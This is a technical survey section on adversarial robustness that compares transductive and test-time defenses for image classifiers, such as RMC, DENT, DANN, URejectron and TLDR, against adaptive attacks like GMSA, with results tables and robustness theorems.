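### When a planned attack fails

Finding a batch that defeats a defense proves that the defense can fail, but an unsuccessful search proves very little, because PGD can miss the shared weakness even in the small example. Suppose each model's loss depends on how close the perturbation is to that model's nearest threshold, or how far past it. At the unaltered photograph, raising δ₁ increases A's loss and reduces B's by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. Both models' δ₂ thresholds are further away than their δ₁ thresholds, so a small change in δ₂ doesn't affect either loss. GMSA-AVG therefore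 stalls there, although δ₂ = 1 would fool both models.

If PGD starts at a random perturbation instead, it stalls 45% of the time. With ten independent starts, the chance that all of them stall is about 0.03%. Random starts can also lead the Fixed Point Attack to δ₂ by luck. Chen and colleagues used a single random start per round in most of their tests, so a more thorough search might have found stronger attacks.

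The attack's loss also has to suit the defense. Palumbo and colleagues tried GMSA on a defense that rejects inputs close to a decision boundary. With the usual loss, GMSA lowered the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 85.3%, while transferring AutoAttack's images lowered it to 75.6%. GMSA is the more elaborate attack, but it did worse because its loss didn't account for rejection. When they changed the loss to favor wrong answers far from the boundary, GMSA lowered the accuracy to 73.9%. Croce and colleagues recommend checking that an adaptive attack is stronger than non-adaptive ones, which would have exposed the problem here.

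The version by Palumbo and colleagues is also the main extension of GMSA since 2022. It can leave an input unaltered, which is sometimes the best choice because their scoring counts the rejection of an unaltered input as an error. The attacker counts how many of the earlier simulated models fail on the unaltered image and on the altered one, then submits the altered image unless the unaltered one causes more failures. Palumbo and colleagues also tried differentiating through an inner search for the nearest boundary, but this took an enormous amount of computation and didn't improve the attack.

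Nobody appears to have published a stronger general method for this problem since then. Recent work on attacking test-time adaptation often has other goals. For instance, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tries to make a model misclassify only inputs that carry a particular trigger. A defense may hold up against GMSA partly because so few people have tried to build a better attack.

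## Results of planned attacks on published transductive defenses

In 2020 and 2021, papers on two defenses that learn from test inputs, RMC and DENT, reported robust accuracies far above those of any static model. Chen and colleagues then attacked both with the Fixed Point Attack and GMSA, which simulate the adaptation in advance. They also tested a method borrowed from another field and a deep-network version of URejectron. Almost all of the reported gains disappeared. The experiments date from 2021, and none of the static CIFAR-10 models in them had a robust accuracy above 58%, compared with 73.71% for the best one today.

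The first three defenses were tested against both transfer attacks from a static model and planned attacks. The planned attacks used PGD, while the attacks on the static models used AutoAttack. For RMC and DENT, Chen and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, so accuracies near 50% are uncertain by about three points in either direction. With that much uncertainty, a two-point gap is very weak evidence of a real difference, though a 50-point gap is still strong evidence.

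### Runtime masking and cleansing

Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, presented RMC as the first defense to learn from unlabeled test data. They wanted to train the network on examples similar to each new input, but an attack can change which examples the network represents as similar. When they attacked a picture of an automobile, most of the training images with the closest representations showed trucks. Training on those images would have pushed the network toward classifying the automobile as a truck.

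This is why RMC's store of examples includes attacked training images paired with their correct labels. The network represents attacked images of every class as similar to images of other classes, so the attacked automobile's nearest neighbors in this store had many different labels instead of mostly "truck".

Wu and colleagues expected training on such a mixture to help in two ways. The update would change the network's gradients before the attacker could use them. They called this masking, and it is close to keeping the final model secret. The second effect, which they called cleansing, is a form of learning in which the network would stop relying on the patterns that attackers exploit, because those patterns would no longer predict the label.

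On CIFAR-10, RMC raised accuracy under PGD from 6.7% to 87.5% with a normally trained network and from 44.3% to 80.7% with an adversarially trained one. The attacker in these tests had access only to the network before adaptation.

Wu and colleagues also designed attacks against RMC itself. One used perturbations chosen to fill the neighborhood with examples of the wrong classes, and accuracy was still 75.4%. Another ran PGD on the network as adapted to the previous inputs, and accuracy fell to 14.9%. They considered the second attack infeasible in practice, because the attacker would have to see everyone's inputs and then submit the next one before anyone else did. They left open whether an attacker who adapts at runtime could do better by altering a whole sequence of inputs.

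One of their experiments comes close to separating the benefit of learning from the benefit of keeping the network secret. They stopped RMC from adapting to the current input and gave the attacker the exact network that would classify it, although that network had still learned from earlier inputs. Its accuracy rose from 6.7% at the start to 11.7% after 100 inputs, 14.3% after 1,000 and 26.2% after 5,000. Learning from earlier inputs therefore gave a real gain of about 20 points, compared with the 81 points RMC had appeared to gain. The 26.2% is also well below the 44.3% that ordinary adversarial training had reached under PGD. Some of the 20 points may come from the stored attacked images with correct labels that RMC trains on, which a developer could also use before deployment.

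Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need the defender's current network. Their attacker used a private copy of RMC to plan changes to 1,000 images, one at a time.

| Data and base model | Static model, AutoAttack | RMC, transferred AutoAttack | RMC, Fixed Point Attack | RMC, stronger version of GMSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
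| MNIST, adversarial training | 87.7% | 95.7% | 59.5% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

The Fixed Point Attack caused almost all of the drop in accuracy, and GMSA's use of a collection of earlier models lowered it by at most about one more percentage point. Against RMC, the attacker mainly had to run RMC's update before submitting the image.

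With an adversarially trained base model, RMC did worse than no adaptation at all. The gap on MNIST is 29 points, too large for the choice of attack to explain. The gap on CIFAR-10 is only 4.7 points, but this is probably an underestimate because the two models faced different attacks. Chen and colleagues measured the same static network with PGD in their earlier preprint and got 46.8%, which makes the gap about seven points. When they repeated the main experiment five times with different random seeds, RMC averaged 38.5% on CIFAR-10 under GMSA-AVG, compared with 43.6% for the static model under AutoAttack.

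It isn't clear why adaptation did harm. On CIFAR-10, RMC raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 90.9%, so the update may have undone some of the adversarial training. That can't be the whole explanation, because on MNIST, RMC lowered accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images.

In the transfer results for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, RMC correctly classified 93.1% of unaltered images but 97.6% of images altered by PGD. An attack that makes images easier to classify is not a useful test. A likely explanation is that the perturbations revealed the correct class. The attacker and the defender had both run PGD against the same base model, so the network could learn from the stored examples what a perturbation for each class looks like.

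An experiment by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they left the attacker's method out of the store, accuracy under a one-step attack fell from 85.3% to 63.1%. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, but the store still contained images made with a closely related attack.

Wu and colleagues also proposed an extension, RMC+, which recomputes the stored attacks as the network changes. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew the network's state after 100 earlier inputs. With a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 75.1% when the attacker ignored the next update, 60.7% under the Fixed Point Attack, and 4.8% under GMSA-MIN. Here the collection of models did matter, probably because a perturbation that fooled one version of the network often failed on the next.

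### Defensive entropy minimization

DENT relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes and is low when the network is confident. For each image, the most robust version of DENT takes six steps that lower the entropy by adjusting the scale and shift of some internal signals. An extra term discourages the network from giving every image in the batch the same class. DENT doesn't change training, so a developer can add it to any suitable network.

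Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack directly on networks with DENT. DENT raised accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 82.3% for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and from 43.2% to 71.8% for another. They reasoned that the attacker tries to push an image across a decision boundary while DENT moves the prediction away from it.

Wang and colleagues expected readers to suspect gradient obfuscation, in which a defense looks robust only because it makes the attacker's gradients useless. A defense can do this with steps that have no usable derivative, with randomness, or with calculations so long that the gradients vanish or explode. They argued that DENT does none of these. Its update is differentiable, numerically stable and deterministic, and even a single step improves robustness.

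They also tried two attacks designed for DENT. In the first, they ran AutoAttack against the static network and gave DENT only the finished images, so that it couldn't respond during the search. Accuracy on these images was 42.0% for the static network and 50.0% with DENT, which they took as evidence that the defender gains by moving last. In the second, they hid a single attacked image among 15 ordinary ones, and DENT still helped.

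Chen and colleagues responded with an attack that doesn't need DENT's gradients. They also attacked the static network and submitted the finished images, but they searched for images that the network misclassified with high confidence. AutoAttack stops improving an image once the network gets it wrong, so many of its images lie just across the decision boundary, where a small update to the network can correct the prediction. Chen and colleagues ran PGD 14 times per image, with random restarts and with each wrong class as a target, and kept the version that gave a wrong class the highest probability.

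They tested DENT on seven adversarially trained networks. The table shows how far DENT's accuracy under each attack was from the static network's accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Attack on DENT | Difference from the static network |
| --- | --- |
| AutoAttack run directly on DENT | +20.8 to +27.3 points |
| AutoAttack's images from the static network | +4.4 to +7.7 points |
| Confident mistakes from the static network | +0.2 to +2.4 points |
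| GMSA, either version | −0.6 to +2.5 points |

One network defended with DENT had 80.1% robust accuracy under direct AutoAttack, but 58.4% against transferred adversarial examples that had been misclassified with high confidence. The static network had 57.3%. The direct attack had therefore missed perturbations that worked. DENT mostly made successful perturbations harder to find, though it may not fit any of the usual categories of gradient obfuscation.

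GMSA did no better against DENT than transferring inputs that the static network confidently misclassified. An attacker therefore hardly needed to anticipate how DENT would adapt, and could defeat it by attacking the static network with a suitable loss. This means that DENT's apparent gain of more than 20 points came mainly from weak testing. The remaining gain of under three points is too small to count as evidence for DENT, given that the attacks differed and the test used 1,000 images.

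Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, found that networks often misclassify attacked images confidently, with low-entropy predictions, and that stronger attacks tend to produce even lower entropy. A defense that lowers the entropy further would strengthen the wrong answer instead of correcting it. Their method first alters the image to raise the entropy and only then lowers it.

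Croce and colleagues made a similar argument about a defense that alters each image to increase the network's confidence in its current answer. The defense keeps the network's decisions, including its mistakes, but the high confidence flattens the loss, which stalls attacks that rely on it. The argument applies less strictly to DENT, which can change some answers because it changes the network and uses the whole batch.

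### Domain-adversarial training

Domain adaptation uses labeled images of one kind to help a network classify unlabeled images of another, such as photographs taken with a different camera. One method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Chen and colleagues tried DANN as a defense by treating the attacked batch as the second kind of image. No one had previously claimed that it was robust.

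A DANN has an encoder, which turns each image into an internal representation, and a predictor, which classifies that representation. A third component, the discriminator, is trained to detect whether a representation came from the training data or the test batch. The encoder is trained to make the predictor more accurate and the discriminator less accurate. If this works, attacked images have representations similar to those of ordinary training images, and what the predictor learned from the training labels may also apply to the attacked images.

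Chen and colleagues trained a new DANN from scratch for every batch, with private randomness and without adversarial training. Any robustness therefore had to come from the batch or from the attacker not knowing the final model.

| Attack on DANN | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Transferred AutoAttack | 97.6% | 66.6% |
| Transferred PGD | 96.7% | 60.5% |
| Fixed Point Attack | 96.8% | 54.0% |
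| GMSA-AVG | 79.4% | 5.5% |
| GMSA-MIN | 6.2% | 8.6% |

A static network of the same kind had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with normal training and 39.5% with adversarial training. DANN's 66.6% would have matched the best static model on RobustBench in March 2021, but its accuracy under GMSA-AVG was only 5.5%.

DANN had probably learned to ignore the perturbations in the batch it received, which helps when the attacker has aimed them at another network. Ten rounds of simulation let the attacker find perturbations that work on many of the networks DANN could produce. Retraining from scratch with fresh randomness didn't prevent this, so the networks must have shared weaknesses that remained despite training on the batch and keeping the randomness secret.

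On MNIST, DANN's accuracy under attack differed by 73 points between the two versions of GMSA. Running only GMSA-AVG would have given 79.4% and made DANN look fairly robust to planned attacks. On CIFAR-10, GMSA-AVG was the slightly stronger attack.

The figures also changed between publications. In the 2021 preprint, the Fixed Point Attack alone reduced DANN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.6%, and both versions of GMSA reduced it to below 1%. DANN's accuracy on unaltered images was 92.1% in the preprint and 89.6% in the later publication, so Chen and colleagues probably changed the training. GMSA defeats DANN in both publications, but the Fixed Point Attack alone does so only in the preprint.

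### URejectron on traffic signs

URejectron can decline to classify an image, so robust accuracy alone isn't enough to evaluate it. Chen and colleagues measured how many errors it made on the images it accepted and how many harmless images it rejected. They used ten classes of German traffic signs and a ResNet-18, a common type of deep network, which classified 99.63% of validation images correctly.

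They ran only the simplest one-round version, as Goldwasser and colleagues did in their experiment with handwritten letters. This version uses a second network to recognize and reject test images that differ from the training data. Each batch was half harmless images and half attacked ones. All the attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the rejection step, so the tests did not include an attacker who anticipated the defense.

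PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 3.66%, but the defense still worked as intended because the second network recognized the altered images. Chen and colleagues then used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The classifier misclassified all of these images, and many passed the rejection step because they were almost identical to clean images.

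In a third test, the harmless half of the batch consisted of slightly brightened images. The classifier was right on 98.9% of them, yet the defense rejected them all. The second network had learned to detect any difference from the training data, whether or not that difference affected the classifier. This would be a serious problem for a car driving from shade into sunlight.

URejectron's theorem doesn't cover the one-round version, so neither failure refutes it. A single trained network can miss attacked images that the full algorithm would find through its exact search for disagreeing classifiers.

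The exact procedure wouldn't have made the deep version work, though. A ResNet-18 can probably memorize the training images while giving almost any labels to the test images, so two such networks could agree on all the training data but disagree on nearly the whole test batch. URejectron would then reject nearly everything, including the clean images. This would keep errors low without violating the theorem, because the bound on rejections exceeds 100% for such a rich class of networks.

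The rejection of brightened images is outside the guarantee for another reason, because these images don't come from the training distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that the theorem doesn't guarantee that harmless changes will be accepted. They considered small perturbations a separate problem that needs its own analysis, even though the theorem allows the attacker to make arbitrary changes.

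### Tests of defenses from 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Croce and colleagues reached similar conclusions about nine other test-time defenses, none of which clearly improved on a robust static model. Newer papers vary in how closely they follow the group's advice on adaptive attacks.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is the clearest case of a paper that omits a test against an attacker who responds to the defense. Its defense, SAFER, protects networks that keep adapting to a stream of images, some of which an attacker may have altered. The experiments vary the attacked share of each batch from 0% to 100%, but they use attacked images prepared in advance so that every method faces the same stream.

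The paper leaves attacks through the adaptation to a separate and much harder study. It notes that such attacks must be tailored to each defense and that SAFER's random image transformations require averaging over many random draws. These difficulties are real, and using the same stream for every method makes comparison easier, but SAFER's figures are equivalent to the transfer results for RMC and DANN, which gave almost no indication of how those defenses would do against a planned attack. The network in the streaming tests also takes only one gradient step per batch of 64 images, which is far easier to simulate than training a DANN from scratch.

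*ATAC* (2025) includes the kind of test that Croce and colleagues asked for. It defends CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. ATAC applies several transformations to an image and measures how each one shifts CLIP's internal representation of it. If the shifts are similar enough, ATAC applies a correction.

ATAC's developers designed two attacks with full access to the transformations, the threshold and the size of the correction. One attack makes the shifts agree so that the correction switches on, while maximizing the whole system's loss over the random transformations. They also built an attack for an earlier defense, TTC, and reported how much further each attack lowered accuracy than ordinary PGD. ATAC corrects a representation and doesn't train a model on the test inputs, so we can learn little from this test about defenses that do.

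Several other recent defenses for CLIP do learn from each test image, by adjusting only the prompt, the text that describes each class. *R-TPT* (2025) makes several altered views of the image, tunes the prompt to lower the entropy of the predictions, and combines the views according to how reliable they seem. *SS-TPT* (2026) uses a measure of each view's quality to guide both the tuning and the final answer, so it can work with fewer views.

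*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports that its version of prompt tuning averaged 45.7% accuracy on attacked images across eight specialized tasks and the large image collection ImageNet. In a related comparison on ImageNet and variants of it, CLIP alone had 0.3% accuracy and the defense had 35.8%.

R-TPT's rise in accuracy from almost nothing to 36% or 46% is not strong evidence of robustness, because RMC and DANN had risen from 0% to 94.2% and 66.6% on CIFAR-10 before anyone simulated them in an attack. R-TPT also lowers entropy at test time, as DENT did. For this kind of defense, the informative figure is accuracy against an attacker who runs the prompt tuning on each candidate image and looks for ones that are still misclassified afterward. This test should be practical because R-TPT adapts to one image at a time and changes only a prompt.

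## Retraining with secret randomness, and adding abstention

Two defenses from Chen and colleagues still performed much better than static models under GMSA, the attack that simulates the defender's training several times in advance. A later defense that added abstention reached a reported 81.6% on CIFAR-10. Little of the gain from any of these defenses seems to come from learning from the batch.

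### Transductive adversarial training

In transductive adversarial training, the defender waits for the batch, then trains a new network from scratch by ordinary adversarial training and uses it to classify the batch. The defender keeps only the random numbers private, including those that set the initial weights and the starting points for PGD.

To attack this defense, Chen and colleagues trained ten networks of their own and searched for perturbations that fooled them together. They then trained another network with independent randomness and counted how many of the perturbations worked on it.

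| Network and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static, AutoAttack | 86.6% | 45.3% |
| Retrained, transferred AutoAttack | 96.1% | 72.1% |
| Retrained, transferred PGD | 96.5% | 59.1% |
| Retrained, Fixed Point Attack | 95.5% | 58.6% |
| Retrained, GMSA-MIN | 95.5% | 57.8% |
| Retrained, GMSA-AVG | 94.3% | 54.1% |

Robust accuracy rose by 7.7 points on MNIST and 8.8 on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Chen and colleagues called this somewhat surprising.

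Some of the gain may come from the choice of attacks, because the static network faced AutoAttack and the retrained one faced attacks based on PGD. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports 47.8% accuracy under PGD and 44.8% under AutoAttack for adversarially trained networks of the same type. If the difference is similar here, subtracting it leaves a gain of about six points on CIFAR-10.

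### Does the method use the test inputs?

Despite the name, no step in the published description trains on the test inputs. The appendix specifies 110 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, with half of each training batch unaltered and half attacked by PGD, and mentions no loss on the test batch. The instructions for the published code, *eval transductive robustness*, list one script that trains all the models and another that runs the evaluation. A defense that learned from the attacked batch would have to train again after each attack.

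The method is therefore almost certainly ordinary adversarial training with the resulting network kept secret. A defender who trained the network a week earlier and hid it would get the same accuracy. Changing the batch doesn't change the model, so the attacker no longer has a bilevel problem to solve, and each round of GMSA only adds another independent network to the collection.

A control experiment could separate learning from secrecy by testing four versions of a defense, with a full attack on each:

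| | Attacker doesn't know the random numbers | Attacker knows the random numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender trains on the batch | Learning and secrecy | Learning only |
| Defender doesn't train on the batch | Secrecy only | Neither |

Transductive adversarial training covers only the bottom row, with 54.1% on the left and 45.3% on the right. The difference between the rows would measure the value of learning. The defender could also train on an attacked batch of other images, to check that any gain comes from this particular batch and not just from extra data.

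Palumbo and colleagues ran both versions in the left column when they tested their method without abstention. On CIFAR-10, training on the batch made no difference under GMSA-AVG. Under GMSA-MIN, they got 60.1% when they trained on the batch and 55.6% when they didn't, so anyone who used only this weaker attack would have concluded that learning from the batch adds 4.5 points. Neither group tested a defender who learns from the batch using random numbers that the attacker knows.

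### Representation matching

The 2021 preprint by Chen and colleagues has a different defense that does use the batch. Adversarial training with representation matching minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\in D'}\big[\ell(F(x'),y)\big] + \alpha \, d\big(p^{\phi}_{D'},\, p^{\phi}_{U'}\big).$$

Here D′ is the training set after PGD has altered it, and U′ is the received batch. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second measures how much the network's internal representations φ differ between the two sets. DANN, which GMSA defeated, also matches representations, but it trains on unaltered images.

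Chen and colleagues reported that robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 41.1% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.6% to 94.3% on MNIST. The defender again had private randomness. The preprint's main results don't include a version that retrains without the matching term.

The later conference paper leaves out representation matching and reports only the simpler method of retraining without it. This gave 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and 94.3% on MNIST, almost the same as retraining with matching. The comparison isn't exact, because the static baselines show that the two experiments used different networks. Still, these results give no sign that matching helped.

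### Shared weaknesses among robust networks

A secret network protects the defender only if it fails on different perturbations from the networks the attacker can train. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that adversarially trained classifiers tend to be sensitive in the same places. For each image, they marked the colour values where the size of the loss gradient exceeded a small threshold, recorded the gradient's sign, and compared these maps between networks.

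Maps from ordinary ImageNet classifiers had almost nothing in common, but those from four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures were consistently similar, and their sensitive regions lay mostly on meaningful parts of the picture. Wang and colleagues warn that switching at random among such models may not protect a defender, because one perturbation could fool several of them.

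Their transfer results are less alarming than the warning. With a budget of 4/255, PGD fooled the four robust classifiers on an average of 30.2% of images when it attacked them directly, with a range of 14.2% to 42.0%. Images made to fool one classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. An attacker who had to guess which of the four was in use would have succeeded about 12% of the time, so hiding the choice would have stopped about three fifths of the successful attacks.

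A secret random seed hides much less from an attacker than a secret architecture does. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, AutoAttack lowered the static network's accuracy by 42.4 points, from 87.7% to 45.3%. GMSA-AVG lowered the secret network's accuracy by 34.4 points, about four fifths as much.

Wang and colleagues saw similar overlap when architectures matched. They tested three robust versions of CLIP's image encoder (FARE, SimCLIP and TeCoA) in otherwise identical systems that answer questions about pictures. Attacks computed on FARE fooled the system with SimCLIP on 11.6% of inputs, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. For pairs that included TeCoA, transferred attacks succeeded about half as often as direct ones.

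They found that attacks transferred most among purification defenses. Perturbations computed through a small diffusion purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against eight other purifiers and an undefended classifier. All these systems used the same classifier, which the attacker had access to, so a defender who also hid the classifier would probably do better.

### Would more simulated models erase the gain?

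Ten simulated networks may be too few. Suppose the attacker trains K networks F₁, …, F<sub>K</sub> and finds the batch V<sub>K</sub> that causes the most errors on them on average. If the search is perfect, then for a new secret network F,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(F, V_K)\big] \;\le\; \max_{V'} \mathbb{E}\big[L(F, V')\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} L(F_j, V_K)\Big].$$

The middle term is the highest expected error an attacker can cause without knowing the secret network. The left side can't exceed it, because V<sub>K</sub> is only one possible attack. The right side can't be lower, because V<sub>K</sub> is the best batch against those K networks.

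An attacker can use this to decide whether to train more networks. If the perturbations cause 46% errors on both the ten simulated networks and a new one, more networks won't help. If they cause 55% errors on the simulated networks and 46% on a new one, training more networks may raise the error on a new one by up to nine points. This upper limit would only be approximate, because PGD doesn't search perfectly. Chen and colleagues don't report the error on their ten networks.

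Going from transferred PGD to GMSA-AVG with ten networks lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 54.1%, so more networks could well lower it further. Under the best possible attacks, a secret network is at least as robust on average as the same network made public, because an attacker who knows the network can still use any attack available to one who doesn't. The gain from secrecy would vanish only if, for almost every vulnerable image, a single perturbation fooled every network that could be fooled on that image. Simulating more networks will therefore probably reduce the gain without removing it entirely, and a better search with the same ten networks might also reduce it.

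Simulating more networks also takes the attacker little compute. The networks don't depend on the batch, so the attacker can train them once and reuse them, while the defender trains a new one for every batch. A defender who retrains for 100 batches does as much training as an attacker who prepares 100 networks.

### What repeated queries would reveal

If the defender keeps the same secret network for many batches, the attacker can learn about it from its answers, for example with Square Attack. The attacker can also use the answers to find which of its own networks behave most like the secret one. With enough queries, robust accuracy should approach that of a public network.

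Retraining for every batch makes old answers much less useful to the attacker, but it also gives the attacker a new chance each time. An image that fools 20% of the networks the defender might train has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if the attacker submits it in ten batches. Chen and colleagues didn't test either kind of repetition, so their 54.1% applies to an attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback.

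### Tramèr's link between rejection and classification

The defender can also abstain, which means rejecting an input instead of classifying it. In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, classifying inputs attacked within some budget is equivalent to classifying or rejecting inputs attacked within twice that budget.

We can turn a classifier h that is correct everywhere within ε/2 of a clean input x into a detector. The detector rejects any input if h gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. The clean input passes this check. If the attacker moves x by up to ε to reach z, the midpoint between them lies within ε/2 of both, so h labels it correctly. If z also passes the check, h gives z the same label as the midpoint, so the detector either labels z correctly or rejects it.

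For the other direction, suppose a detector accepts x with the correct label and never accepts a wrong label within ε of x. A classifier can then label any input z within ε/2 of x by searching for a point within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts and returning that point's label. At least one such point exists, namely x, and all of them lie within ε of x, so they have the correct label. The search may take far too long in practice.

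Researchers have mostly used this result to question claims about detectors. A detector with very high accuracy at 8/255 would imply that an equally accurate classifier exists at 4/255, possibly better than any known one.

Palumbo and colleagues turned the construction into a defense by replacing the exhaustive check with PGD, which searches for a nearby point where the label changes. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 4/255 without rejection was 56.4%, and the score at 8/255 with rejection was the same. For a larger WideResNet, the figures were 60.2% and 60.1%. These networks were static, so they did not learn from the test batch.

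### The theorem with the batch and abstention

Palumbo and colleagues then combined Tramèr's idea with the doubled-radius theorem for transductive learners. The error bound is unchanged and grows linearly with the VC dimension d, but some classifier in the class now has to be perfectly robust only at radius 2ε/3 instead of 2ε.

The proof uses a point q one third of the way from the clean input x to the submitted input z:

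1. The distance from x to q is at most ε/3. The doubled-radius theorem therefore applies at an attack radius of ε/3, and its condition concerns radius 2ε/3. It covers any h that is correct within ε/3 of the training inputs and gives a constant label within ε/3 of each q. Such an h mislabels q for only a small share of inputs.
2. The distance from q to z is at most 2ε/3, so the balls of radius ε/3 around q and z have a point in common.
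3. If h gives the same label everywhere within ε/3 of z, this is also the label of q. The defender accepts z and is correct whenever h is correct at q.
4. If the label changes within ε/3 of z, the defender rejects z.

When the attacker leaves an input unaltered, x, q and z coincide, so the defender doesn't reject it.

The learner is given z but not q. To cover every possible q, it has to find a classifier whose label stays constant within ε of z. The proof guarantees that such a classifier exists only under the old condition at 2ε, so the weaker condition doesn't ensure that the learner will find one. A classifier that is constant within ε of every test input also never triggers the rejection rule on those inputs, so abstention adds nothing in this case.

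The learner can also succeed if only one classifier in the class could satisfy the requirements for any possible q. Palumbo and colleagues give an example in which half the inputs are at −1 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1. The attacker can move each input by less than 1.5, and the class consists of thresholds at whole numbers. Without abstention, the attacker can move every input to 0 and force an error rate of about 50%. With abstention, the learner places the threshold at 0, rejects inputs close to it and makes no errors.

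The defender doesn't need the batch in this example, however. Once the training data contain both points, they determine the threshold, so a static classifier with the same rejection rule does equally well.

In 2024, the known bounds for static learners with abstention grew exponentially with d, so the theorem looked like a large improvement. But the bagging theorem of August 2026 gives a static learner with an error of order d/n at radius ε/2, provided some classifier in the class is perfectly robust at that radius. Adding Tramèr's rejection rule extends this bound to radius ε. The condition at ε/2 is weaker than the one at 2ε/3, and the static learner always returns a classifier.

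### The TLDR defense and its attack

The practical defense, TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection), trains a new network with private randomness, using adversarial training plus the test-batch term that made no difference on CIFAR-10 without abstention. The defender then uses PGD to search within a quarter of the attack budget around each test input for a point where the network's label changes, and rejects the input if there is a hit. The theorem suggests a third of the budget, but a quarter worked best for static networks.

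To defeat TLDR, an attacker needs images that the network misclassifies and that lie far enough from a decision boundary to be accepted. Palumbo and colleagues built a loss for this purpose:

$$L_{\mathrm{REJ}}(z,y) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(h(z),y) + \lambda' \,\lVert z - p(z) \rVert.$$

The first term rewards a wrong answer. In the second, p(z) is the point within the rejection radius where the network's two most probable classes are closest to a tie. This point is close to z when a decision boundary is nearby, but tends to lie at the edge of the neighbourhood, making the distance large, when the whole neighbourhood is in one class. The attack turns off the second term while the image is still correctly classified, because the image must first cross a boundary to be misclassified.

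On a static network with rejection, this loss lowered the score to 45.8%, compared with 52.4% for the usual loss and 59.2% for AutoAttack. Palumbo and colleagues checked it with a binarization test, which plants adversarial examples and counts how often the attack finds one. On CIFAR-10 the attack found one in about 97% of trials, but random sampling succeeded in more than 80%. On MNIST the attack's success rate ranged from 93.5% to 95.3%, slightly below the required 95% in some settings. They acknowledge that a somewhat stronger attack may exist. The test covers only static networks, so it can't show whether ten rounds of simulation were enough.

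Results for another distance measure suggest that some of the attacks were weak. Under an l2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, AutoAttack reduced a static MNIST network to 0% accuracy, while transductive adversarial training had 91.3% under GMSA. Neither a secret seed nor learning from the batch is likely to explain so large a difference, so GMSA's PGD search probably missed many perturbations that AutoAttack would have found.

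### Where the gain comes from

With a ResNet-20, TLDR scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10. The separate tests by Palumbo and colleagues allow a rough breakdown:

| Version of the defense | Attack | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static adversarial training | AutoAttack | 44.8% |
| New network with secret randomness | GMSA | 51.6% |
| Secret network with abstention | GMSA, adjusted for rejection | 72.5% |
| Secret network with abstention and the test-batch term | GMSA, adjusted for rejection | 73.9% |

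Abstention accounts for 20.9 points, although the scoring also changes at that step. Training on the batch accounts for 1.4 points. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how much results vary over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether a difference this small is reliable.

With a WideResNet, TLDR scored 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. There is no breakdown for these results. A static WideResNet with rejection scored 60.1% on CIFAR-10, 21.5 points lower than TLDR. Secrecy, the batch and differences in training or attacks could all have contributed to the gap.

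Palumbo and colleagues also attacked the one-round version of URejectron with a form of GMSA that accounts for its rejection step. URejectron's best score on CIFAR-10 was 14.5%, at a setting where it rejected nothing. At low thresholds it rejected nearly everything and scored close to zero.

### How the score treats rejected inputs

The 81.6% differs from ordinary robust accuracy in what counts as an error. The defender makes an error if it gives an altered image a wrong label or fails to give an unaltered image the correct one. Rejecting an altered image is therefore a success, however slight the alteration. For example, a defense that rejected every slightly brightened traffic sign would make no errors on those images.

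TLDR rejected 11.1% of the images in the 81.6% experiment. It correctly labeled between 70.5% and 81.6% of all images, depending on how many of the rejected images were altered. This range can't be fairly compared with the best static model's 73.71%, because the attacker had no reason to cause rejections. If rejections counted as errors, an attacker could try to cause as many as possible, and TLDR's accuracy might be much lower.

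On MNIST, the score can be much higher than the share of images labeled correctly. A static network with rejection scored 96.8% while rejecting 85.2% of the images, so it correctly labeled at most about 15% of them. TLDR rejected from 12.6% to 79.6% of the images in different experiments, yet its score stayed near 97%.

Palumbo and colleagues argue that the settings can be compared because abstention also gives the defender a new way to fail, by rejecting a clean image. Their scoring is more lenient than the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, which counts rejecting a legitimate input as a failure even if the attacker replaced that input in the batch.

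A fairer comparison would give a static model the same option to reject. The best static model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% of images attacked at 8/255. If its accuracy falls roughly evenly as the attack budget grows, its accuracy at 4/255 would be about 84%. With Tramèr's rejection rule, the model would then score about 84% at 8/255, without a secret network or a test batch.

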